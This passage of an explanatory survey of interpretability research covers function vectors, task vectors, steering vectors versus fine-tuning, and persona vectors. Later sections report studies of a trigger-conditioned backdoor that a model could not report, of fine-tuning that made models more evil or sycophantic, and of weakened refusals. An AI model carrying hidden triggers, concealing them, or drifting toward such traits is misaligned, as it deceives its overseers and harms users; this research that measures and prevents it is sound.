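Next, they shuffled the answers among the examples, giving prompts such as "hot → down, up → cold, fast →". These have the same words and format, but the pairs no longer show the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts and left everything else to run as usual. This is activation patching. The head's causal indirect effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

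$$\mathrm{CIE}_j = f(\tilde p \mid a_j := \bar a_j)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If "slow" had a probability of 0.10 before the patch and 0.16 after it, the head would score 0.06. Todd and colleagues repeated this for every head and averaged the scores over prompts and tasks. They then took the set $\mathcal A$ of heads with the largest effects and summed their average outputs for the antonym task:

$$v = \sum_{j \in \mathcal A} \bar a_j$$

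This sum is the function vector, $v$. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads, the researchers used only ten heads, which mostly attend to the answers in the examples. Finally, they gave the model a new word without examples and added $v$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

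| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model gets right with ten correct examples, so a score of 57.5% means that the vector reproduces a little over half of the prompt's correct answers. For antonyms alone, the score was 48%.

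The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. The French vector sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French, though the examples contained only single words.

A function vector cannot produce antonyms just by adding a fixed shift from one word's vector to another's. If adding $u$ to "hot" gives "cold", adding it to "cold" gives "hot" plus $2u$, which is "hot" only if $u$ is zero. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow. The team also built vectors to match the 100 tokens that each function vector most strongly promotes. The vector built for antonyms gave the right answer only 4.8% of the time, so the function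 vector must contain more than a list of likely words.

Some function vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list. They took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. On GPT-J, the combined vector scored 60%, while a prompt with ten examples scored 32%. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and the prompt scored 45%.

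### A similar vector at the arrow

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole activation at the last arrow instead of summing the outputs of selected heads. They wanted to separate the model's use of the examples from its use of the query. To test the query "corn" with the examples "apple → red, lime → green", they first ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, "plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one. The saved vector therefore could not depend on "corn", and the examples could affect the second run only through that vector.

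On 18 simple tasks, Hendel and colleagues' method kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the models reached only 10 to 20% with neither examples nor the intervention. Todd and colleagues had much less success when they averaged whole activations and added them to GPT-J, which reached 9.5% accuracy without examples. The two results are hard to compare because Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation instead of adding to it, and chose the best layer for each model.

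Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task while the prompt gave examples of another. When the examples showed verbs in the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, LLaMA 7B produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the examples had little influence on the answer.

Ilharco and colleagues had already introduced the name "task vector" with another meaning, the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the original. Adding their vector changes the model for every input, whereas adding Hendel's changes the activations at one token.

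Hendel and colleagues did not explain how a model forms its task vector or how later layers use it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies the heads that write the task into an internal slot and a gate that controls whether the model reads it.

### Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads

If models have both induction heads and function-vector heads, few-shot learning could depend on either. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They scored every head for induction and, using Todd's method, for its function-vector effect. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the models, with ten examples per prompt.

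The researchers mainly used ablation, which disables a head to see what the model can no longer do. They replaced each head's output with its average over the task data. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but can give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive.

The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the best induction heads could therefore do damage because some of them also carry function vectors.

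In the first test, which did not correct for this problem, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy most, but removing induction heads also hurt it more than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt then removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still cut accuracy sharply. The difference between the two kinds of heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

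This partly explains why Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. A model has many opportunities to repeat names and phrases in a long text, but repeating them is a different skill from working out a task from ten examples.

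Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

Induction may be a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads that once had high induction scores may now do several jobs at once, so that induction takes up a smaller share of their attention. Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation because heads with a strong function-vector effect and little induction still matter for accuracy. However, that explanation does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores, and they did not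 remove induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop. Few-shot accuracy also started to rise around step 1,000, long before function-vector heads appeared, so something else must have produced the early gains.

### Recognizing a task and learning a mapping

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, got a result that seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's. When they set the outputs of the top 10% of induction heads in Llama 2 70B to zero, accuracy on text classification fell from 80.6% to 2.5%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 79.1%. Their datasets have two to six labels each, so guessing among the labels would have scored far more than 2.5%. The model must have mostly stopped answering with any of them.

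The results may differ because Yang and colleagues did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablation, and removing 10% of all heads makes overlap more likely. They also tested only classification, where the correct word is often in the prompt for an induction head to copy. The different ablation method is probably not the reason, since Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they set outputs to zero.

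The collapse makes more sense if we divide in-context learning into two parts, as Pan and colleagues do. Task recognition is identifying the kind of answer the prompt calls for, such as "positive" or "negative". Task learning is using the examples to work out which inputs go with which answers. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads for each part in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

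Every label has a vector that the model uses to calculate the label's score from the final activation. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by these label vectors, and let $u_{y^*}$ be the vector of the correct label. For a head with output $a$, the scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a\rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over wrong } y' \text{ of } a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})}{\lVert P a\rVert}$$

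Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and "positive" is correct. A head with output (3,3,0) promotes both labels equally, so it scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head with output (1,−1,4) scores 1.4 on both, because the small part of its output that concerns the labels, (1,−1,0), points directly from "negative" to "positive".

Removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and removing them also made the model stop giving valid labels, which fits the collapse to 2.5%.

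Yang, Cho and Inoue also changed the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no mapping left to learn, removing learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "1", removing the original recognition heads had much less effect. The second result suggests that these heads are tied to particular label words, which is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's findings, that recognition heads are fairly consistent across datasets with different labels.

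"Learning" may also be too strong a word. A model trained on the web can tell a good review from a bad one without any examples, so a head that promotes the right label may not have learned anything from the prompt. A better test is to change the labels in the examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) did this with seven small models of several architectures. Where the options were "hate", "neutral" and "non-hate", for example, it consistently replaced the correct answer with one of the wrong ones. All the models learned to give the changed answers to some extent, which they could not have done only by recognizing a familiar task.

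The geometry of the activations suggests that examples mostly help with recognition in ordinary classification. In the geometry paper, Yang and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could separate groups such as positive and negative reviews using the model's activations, and whether the groups differed along the direction the model uses to choose between the label words. Accuracy depends on both. For example, if positive reviews lie to the right and negative ones to the left, but the model chooses a label by height, it will do badly even though the groups are easy to separate.

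The model could already distinguish the reviews without examples. Separability was nearly the same with and without them, despite a gap of about 80% in accuracy. The examples mainly helped the model express the distinction, by improving the alignment with the label words in the middle and later layers. Removing induction heads reduced this alignment but left separability largely intact.

Different heads seem to matter when the model writes whole sentences. Yang, Cho and Inoue took head outputs from prompts with examples and added them to a run without any. Recognition heads worked best for classification, but learning heads did better for writing film reviews with a given sentiment, as graded by a language model. The shop's formal answers are closer to the review task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that most research on these vectors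 has used tasks that are easy to infer and answers of a single token.

### Instructions and examples use different heads

The shop's owner could replace the examples with the instruction "Answer formally". If models had one internal representation for each task, the instruction and the examples should produce the same vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this on about 50 of Todd's tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025).

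They extracted a function vector from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so their comparison prompts were unrelated text, instructions for other tasks, or tokens sampled from the model that were about as probable as the instruction. In the best models, adding the vector to a prompt without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

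But the vectors came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance. Each vector also worked best in the kind of prompt it came from.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. But adding the same vector twice did as well in some models and tests, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. The heads provide more convincing evidence that the two vectors contain different information, though Davidson and colleagues point out that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

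In the OLMo 2 family, the instruction vectors also became more effective after fine-tuning on example answers and again after training on human preferences, while vectors from examples already worked in the base model. An instruction and a set of examples can therefore produce the same answer through largely different heads, even though both are prompts.

### What ablation and patching can prove

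Ablating a head tests whether the model needs it for a task, while patching or adding a vector tests whether certain activations are enough to produce the behavior. Tests on other architectures show that neither result implies the other.

State-space models, such as Mamba and Mamba2, compress the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of keeping keys and values for every earlier token. Hybrid models combine this design with attention. Wang and colleagues treated the parallel channels of a state-space layer as if they were attention heads and applied Todd's method to models of about a billion parameters. On tasks that require recalling facts or words, adding function vectors helped the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids. In the hybrids, the effective heads were mostly in the attention layers.

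Removing the top-scoring heads hurt Mamba2 about as much as the other models, but adding their average outputs to a prompt without examples hardly helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that Mamba2 learns from examples differently. These heads could be necessary for the task without carrying a description of it, in which case removing them would hurt performance but adding their outputs would not restore it. Task information could also be spread over many heads that each have little effect alone.

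Ablation can also understate a head's importance if other heads can compensate for its removal. Yin and Steinhardt's result means that the models they tested can perform these tasks without pure induction heads, not that the heads contribute nothing when present.

Barez and colleagues warn that steering may work by a path the model doesn't normally use. This is less of a worry for function vectors in transformers, since the ablations show that the model needs the heads that supply the vector. But different sets of heads can be used to build the vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs on a task deviate from a predicted average. On its language task, only two of its ten heads matched those found by Todd's method, yet its vector scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for Todd's.

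A failure to transfer is even harder to interpret. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. Gemma may represent tasks differently, or the experiments may have used the wrong heads, layer or strength.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in transformers, adding function vectors had smaller and less consistent effects on tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, and made Qwen2.5 1.5B worse at them. The heads that mattered most for these tasks were mostly different from those for recall. So the good results for antonyms and capitals may not extend to tasks where the model has to interpret its input.

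### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a kind of task where the task vector fails even though the prompt works. They combined a task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch each letter's case. The table gives Llama 7B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and with a Hendel-style task vector.

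| Task | One way: prompt | One way: vector | Both ways: prompt | Both ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

With the vector, the model usually gave the right letter, but the letter's case was almost random. The French result is less informative because the model did poorly in both directions at once even with the prompt.

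Dong and colleagues explain this with a theory that connects task vectors to gradient descent. They propose that a task vector acts like one artificial example, a weighted sum of the real ones, and so can teach only the limited kind of mapping that a single example can.

To see why, let (1,0) stand for lower case and (0,1) for upper case. The two examples map (1,0) to (0,1) and (0,1) to (1,0). One gradient step of size 1 from zero weights, using both examples, adds the outer products of their outputs and inputs:

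$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two cases correctly. If we first add the examples together, we get a single example with input (1,1) and output (1,1), and the same step gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

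This sends either case to (1,1), an equal mixture of the two, much like the model's near-random choice.

Changing the proportions does not help. A matrix made from one example has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. If it maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both vectors must lie on that line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$, which must equal 1, so $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$. Dong and colleagues identify $y = x$ with copying, where the vector scored 98%, and $y = -x$ with antonyms.

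The theory predicts the pattern well, but its proofs concern transformers with linear attention, and the vectors for "happy" and "sad" are not exact opposites. The failure may also come from how the researchers extracted the vector. By the last arrow, the model may already have computed that this query needs a capital letter, and the saved activation would then push it toward the wrong answer on a query that needs a lowercase one. The experiment shows that this vector did not carry the two-way task, but another vector might.

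### Function vectors and weight updates

The rank-one theorem applies to every prompt, so function vectors cannot contradict it. The implicit update reproduces the effect of everything the prompt adds to the attention output, including the part from function-vector heads. Both accounts describe the same computation, but the theorem's update is specific to one query, while the experiments show that, for many simple tasks, a few heads produce much of the prompt's effect and their average output also works for other queries.

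A fixed vector can only approximate a prompt's effect, because that effect varies between queries. On Todd's six tasks, one vector still reproduced 57.5% of the prompt's successes in GPT-J and 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. A fixed vector does much worse when the required change depends on the query, as in switching between upper and lower case.

The claim that the model learns from its examples by gradient descent competes with the weaker claim that it only selects a task it can already do. Selection better explains results on antonyms and capital cities, because ten examples cannot contain the capital of every country. But selection cannot explain how models learn reversed labels. Dong's theory allows for both, since the later layers could take gradient steps using the task vector as an example. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes that function vectors store a running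 summary of the examples, while MLPs determine what to measure next and attention collects it from the prompt. This allows many more algorithms than gradient descent, but the theory does not cover softmax attention. For mappings that a language model has to learn from its prompt, neither theory has experimental support as strong as the evidence for function vectors on simple recall.

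## When a weight update amounts to a steering vector

For many simple tasks, one fixed vector can replace much of what a prompt does, and it might also replace some fine-tuning. Suppose the shop's owner fine-tunes the assistant on a thousand formal answers. Training changes millions of weights, but if those changes only push every activation in the same direction, toward formality, the owner could discard them and keep a single vector. Researchers have looked for such cases by working out mathematically when a weight change and a steering vector have the same effect, and by measuring how training shifted the activations of fine-tuned models.

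### From a vector to a weight change and back

Turning a steering vector into a weight change is easy. Suppose a layer computes $Wh + c$, where $c$ is its bias, a vector that it adds to every output. Steering with $v$ gives $Wh + c + v$, the output of the same layer with the bias $c + v$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore write all the methods in one formula:

$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (c + m_2\,\Delta c)$$

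Steering changes only a layer's bias, LoRA changes only its weight matrix, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both. When Xu and colleagues scaled each kind of change up and down in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the effects followed similar curves. The target behavior at first grew in proportion to the strength of the change and then leveled off, while text quality fell as the strength moved away from zero.

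The reverse does not hold in general, because $\Delta W h$ depends on the input and $\Delta c$ does not. The smallest LoRA update has rank one. Written as $b\,a^\top$, it gives

$$(W + b\,a^\top)\,h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

The update always adds a multiple of $b$, and $a \cdot h$ sets the multiple. If $a \cdot h$ is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for three customers' questions, the update adds $0.9b$, $b$ and $1.1b$. Adding $b$ every time would be off by at most $0.1b$, so this fine-tuning is equivalent to a steering vector for most practical purposes. If $a \cdot h$ were 0, 1 and −1 instead, the update would add nothing for the first customer, $b$ for the second and $-b$ for the third, and no fixed vector could replace it.

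Each activation $h$ is the sum of the average over all inputs, $\bar h$, and a remainder, $u$, that varies from input to input. The coefficient is therefore $a \cdot h = a \cdot \bar h + a \cdot u$, which is nearly constant if $a \cdot u$ is always small compared with $a \cdot \bar h$. A LoRA update of rank 64 adds 64 vectors, each with a coefficient of this form. If all the coefficients are nearly constant, the vectors add up to nearly the same vector for every input, so even a high-rank update can amount to a steering vector.

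### Small changes inside a block

Fine-tuning usually also changes the matrices inside the MLP. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how well steering can imitate such changes when they are small. Without its biases, the MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$. Let $m = \sigma(W_1 h)$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\sigma$ at $W_1 h$. Adding $\Delta h$ before the MLP changes its output by about

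$$W_2 D\, W_1\,\Delta h$$

while changing the weights changes it by about

$$W_2 D\,\Delta W_1\, h + \Delta W_2\, m$$

Both formulas are first-order, so they omit products of small changes. The term with $\Delta W_1$ has the same form as the effect of steering, but $\Delta W_2\, m$ has no counterpart in steering, because steering before the MLP leaves the second matrix unchanged. The same extra term appears for the gated MLPs in most current models.

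Even for the part of the update that steering can match, the steering vector must change with the input. Let $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = 2$, and let $\sigma$ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For $h = 3$, raising $W_1$ to 1.1 changes the output from 6 to 6.6, and so does adding 0.3 to $h$. For $h = 1$, the new weight gives 2.2, but adding 0.3 gives 2.6. The right amount to add is $0.1h$. In a larger MLP, some $\Delta h$ can often also make up for the missing term $\Delta W_2\, m$ on any one input, but another input may need a different $\Delta h$, as with the rank-one patches for prompts.

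Steering after the MLP can supply the missing term directly, since it acts on the output of $W_2$. Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the whole block instead, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. In a Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the block's, so an edit based on the MLP alone leaves out much of what attention and earlier layers contribute. The choice matters only when the edit is computed from the activation, because a fixed vector added at either point changes the block's output by the same amount.

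Adila and colleagues trained edits of that kind. Their main version is $h \leftarrow h + BAh$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices as in LoRA, and it is applied after every block. They tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using reading questions (BoolQ), pronoun puzzles (Winogrande), school science (ARC Challenge), math problems (GSM8K and AQuA) and nested list operations (ListOps). At rank 8, the edits had about 0.04% as many trained values as full fine-tuning, and their average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of it. On Qwen 3 4B, however, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while the edits scored 0.9 points below it.

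These results are for input-dependent edits, which are more like LoRA than a steering vector. Adila and colleagues also trained one fixed vector per layer, which tests more directly whether fine-tuning amounts to steering. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks, in percentage points relative to full fine-tuning.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Edit after each block, rank 1 | Fixed vector in each layer |
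|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The fixed vectors do better than one might expect, considering that they shift the activations the same way for every input. But the averages include some large gaps. On ListOps, Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with fixed vectors and 77.1% after full fine-tuning. Two models with similar accuracy may also fail on different questions.

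### What neither route can do alone

A small example from Adila and colleagues shows that weight changes and activation edits can do different things. A block outputs $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ comes through the residual stream and the ReLU stands for the MLP. The block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. Suppose we want it to output $2x$ instead, so that 1 still becomes 2 but −1 becomes −2.

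Fine-tuning the matrix after the ReLU changes the block's output to $x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. At $x = -1$ the ReLU returns zero, so the output is −1 for any $\alpha$. Multiplying the original block's output by $\beta$ instead gives $2\beta$ at $x = 1$ and $-\beta$ at $x = -1$, so the two outputs can't be equal and opposite unless both are zero. Combining the two edits with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$ gives $2x$, which neither edit can produce alone.

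A real MLP has more than one hidden unit, and with two it could compute $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Fine-tuning alone could then be enough. The example proves a limit on changes to one matrix, but experiments would have to show whether that limit matters in practice.

Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and the activation edits together. Without further constraints, both learned to push the activations in much the same directions, which suggests that they learn similar things from the same data. To separate them, the researchers removed any component of the edit's output that lay in directions LoRA could already reach.

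They report that combining the two routes gains up to 3.8 points. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, where the combination scored 88.5% and LoRA of rank 8 scored 84.7%. But LoRA of rank 16, which trains slightly more values than the combination, scored 88.4%. Across three models and three tasks, the combination beat the larger LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times, including a 5-point loss on Winogrande with Llama 3.2 1B. The evidence that the two routes complement each other is therefore weak.

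### Estimating a training step from its effect on activations

If a small weight change acts like a shift in the activations, one could calculate the shift that training would cause and add it without training the model. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, do this for one step of gradient descent on a handful of examples. Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for a new query $x$ at some layer, $\theta$ the weights, and $L_i$ the loss on example $i$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the activation by about

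$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\;\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L_i$ gives how the weights should move to fit the example, and $\nabla_\theta Z(x)$ gives how such a move affects the new query. Computing $\nabla_\theta Z(x)$ for every query takes a lot of compute, so Sharma and Trivedi use two shortcuts.

One method is to take a finite difference, which means running the query through the original model and through a copy whose weights have moved a tiny fraction of a gradient step, subtracting the original's activation from the copy's, and scaling the difference up to a full step. In the earlier regression example, one step raised the prediction from 0 to 3. A step a thousandth as large raises it by 0.003, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 3 again. The result is exact here because the example is linear, but it is an approximation in a language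 model.

The other shortcut assumes that each example affects every query equally. The shift then doesn't depend on the query, so it is an ordinary steering vector, the average direction in which the examples' activations should move to reduce the loss. Sharma and Trivedi show that difference-in-means is a special case. If the loss falls as the distance between the activations for wanted and unwanted answers grows, its gradient points along their difference. This makes the usual steering vector look like a training step, but this loss was chosen to produce that vector, and nobody fine-tunes a model on it.

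The researchers tested both versions with 50 examples on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the finite-difference version raised the rate of choosing to refuse from 62% to 98% and the rate of choosing the hallucinated answer from 70% to 96%, compared with 86% for difference-in-means. But it lowered the rate of choosing short-term rewards, which it was meant to raise, from 76% to 60%. The effects were much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. The average hallucination score, assigned by a language model, rose only from 3.0 to 3.3 out of 10.

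The version with a fixed vector did little on most of these questions but was clearly better at predicting how different demographic groups answer opinion polls. This is puzzling because the finite difference should approximate a training step more closely, and Sharma and Trivedi do not identify the cause. They compared their method with prompting and other kinds of steering, so the results show that an estimated training step can steer a model, but not that the steered model behaves like one that took the step.

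### LoRA adapters that add one direction

A fine-tuned model can be algebraically equivalent to a steered model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether training produces such models by analyzing the internals of several that had generalized in surprising ways. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer quite different questions. For example, a model trained only on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities may be able to say that City 12345 is Tokyo and answer questions about life there.

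Wang and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B and four tasks from earlier research:

- choosing the risky option, or the safe one, in many scenarios, and then describing one's own attitude to risk
- choosing the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and then reporting that such a trigger exists
- identifying a city from distances and directions
- describing a function, such as $3x + 2$, after seeing only inputs and outputs under a codename

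They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs, either in all layers or in a single layer. For the risk task, an adapter in one well-chosen layer worked as well as adapters in all layers. For the cities and functions tasks, adapters in all layers hardly generalized, while an adapter in one layer did generalize, probably because it overfitted less. The explanation below therefore covers single-layer adapters.

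They recorded the vector that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. On all three tasks where they tried this, nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter therefore added vectors almost always along a single direction, up to sign, even though its rank of 64 allowed 64 independent directions.

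The adapter's vector could still vary between inputs. Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking the absolute value also ignores sign, so an adapter that switched its vector off or reversed it for some inputs would have scored just as well. In terms of the earlier formula, the test shows that $b$ stays the same but doesn't measure $a \cdot h$. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the shared direction, scaled it to the adapter's average strength, and added it to the original model at every token. On the functions task this matched the adapter in early layers, but its results were more variable and it generalized worse. The constant part accounts for much of the adapter's effect, though apparently not all of it.

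They also trained steering vectors from scratch on the same data, without any adapter, and these did as well as LoRA or better on risk, cities and functions. For cities and functions, however, they added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. This is a simple rule, such as adding "Tokyo" wherever "City 12345" appears, rather than a constant shift of the whole text.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and uses it in many circuits, so training only has to find a vector that activates it. The vector for safe choices fits this explanation well. The words closest to it include "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions" in several languages, although "clarinet" is also among them. The vector for Tokyo has no such obvious meaning. Five training runs on the same function produced vectors that were not very similar to each other, and none was close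 to the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and its codename. If training finds an existing concept, many different vectors must be able to activate it.

In the trigger task, a single vector made the model choose riskily when the trigger was present and safely when it was absent, even though the vector was added to the last token in both cases. Accuracy was nearly 100% on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes the last token's queries so that attention heads pick up information from the trigger when there is one. Restoring the original queries in all layers removed the effect. So a constant shift in the activations can produce behavior that depends on the prompt. But neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, and with either one, it did worse at this than the original model.

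### Training along a persona vector

Character traits are good candidates for this kind of learning, since a model's training data contains all sorts of characters. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Their method is difference-in-means with most of the manual work automated. Given a trait and a short description of it, a language model writes prompts that call for the trait or its opposite, along with questions that bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model keeps the answers that fit their prompts. The persona vector for each layer is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, averaged over the tokens of the answers.

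Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on data that produces these traits, sometimes indirectly. For example, training on wrong answers to math problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Across datasets, the increase in a trait correlated strongly with how far training had moved the activations along that trait's vector. They could also predict the increase before training by comparing the dataset's answers with the model's own answers along the same direction. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but also lowered the model's general ability.

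The correlation shows that part of what fine-tuning does is shift the activations along a direction the original model already had, but not how much of the behavior comes from that shift. A method that Chen and colleagues call preventative steering is more informative. They add the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning on the bad data, then remove it after training. When they add the "evil" vector this way, the model ends up less evil than after ordinary fine-tuning.

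For example, let $s$ be the push along the trait's direction that comes from the weights, starting at 0, and suppose the model fits the training data best when the total push is 2. Ordinary training raises $s$ to 2. If a steering vector already adds 2 during training, $s$ stays at 0, and removing the vector afterwards leaves the model as it was. If the vector adds 3, training lowers $s$ to −1, and once the vector is removed, the model shows less of the trait than it did originally.

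Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, checked whether this happens in Qwen 2.5 7B. The gradient pushed the activations further toward evil without the vector and pushed them back with it. On strongly evil training data, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the direction matters. The method also removed much of the existing trait when Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model, as the example with −1 would suggest.

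A constant vector can therefore take over much of what the weights would otherwise have learned. But when the researchers removed the part of the gradient that lies along the persona vector, preventative steering became weaker without failing, so the reversed push is not the whole explanation. The method also blocks harmless learning. When all the evil answers were in capital letters, the ordinary fine-tuned model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the protected one wrote only 50.8%. (Inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt in place of the vector, had a similar cost but a much smaller effect on the gradient.)

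Results on other traits are weaker. *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) favored the method because it preserved general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, whose scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. But the traits mostly survived. At the highest strength tested, sycophancy was still 28 to 76% after training on sycophantic data, and hallucination was 70 to 95%, compared with 89 to 100% across both traits without the vector.

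Tang and colleagues also found that the hallucination vector affected refusals more than hallucination. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the vector prevented this. These figures come from single training runs, but the gap is large. A persona vector evidently affects more than the trait it is named after, and captures only part of what training does to produce that trait.

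### Why the general direction is easier to learn

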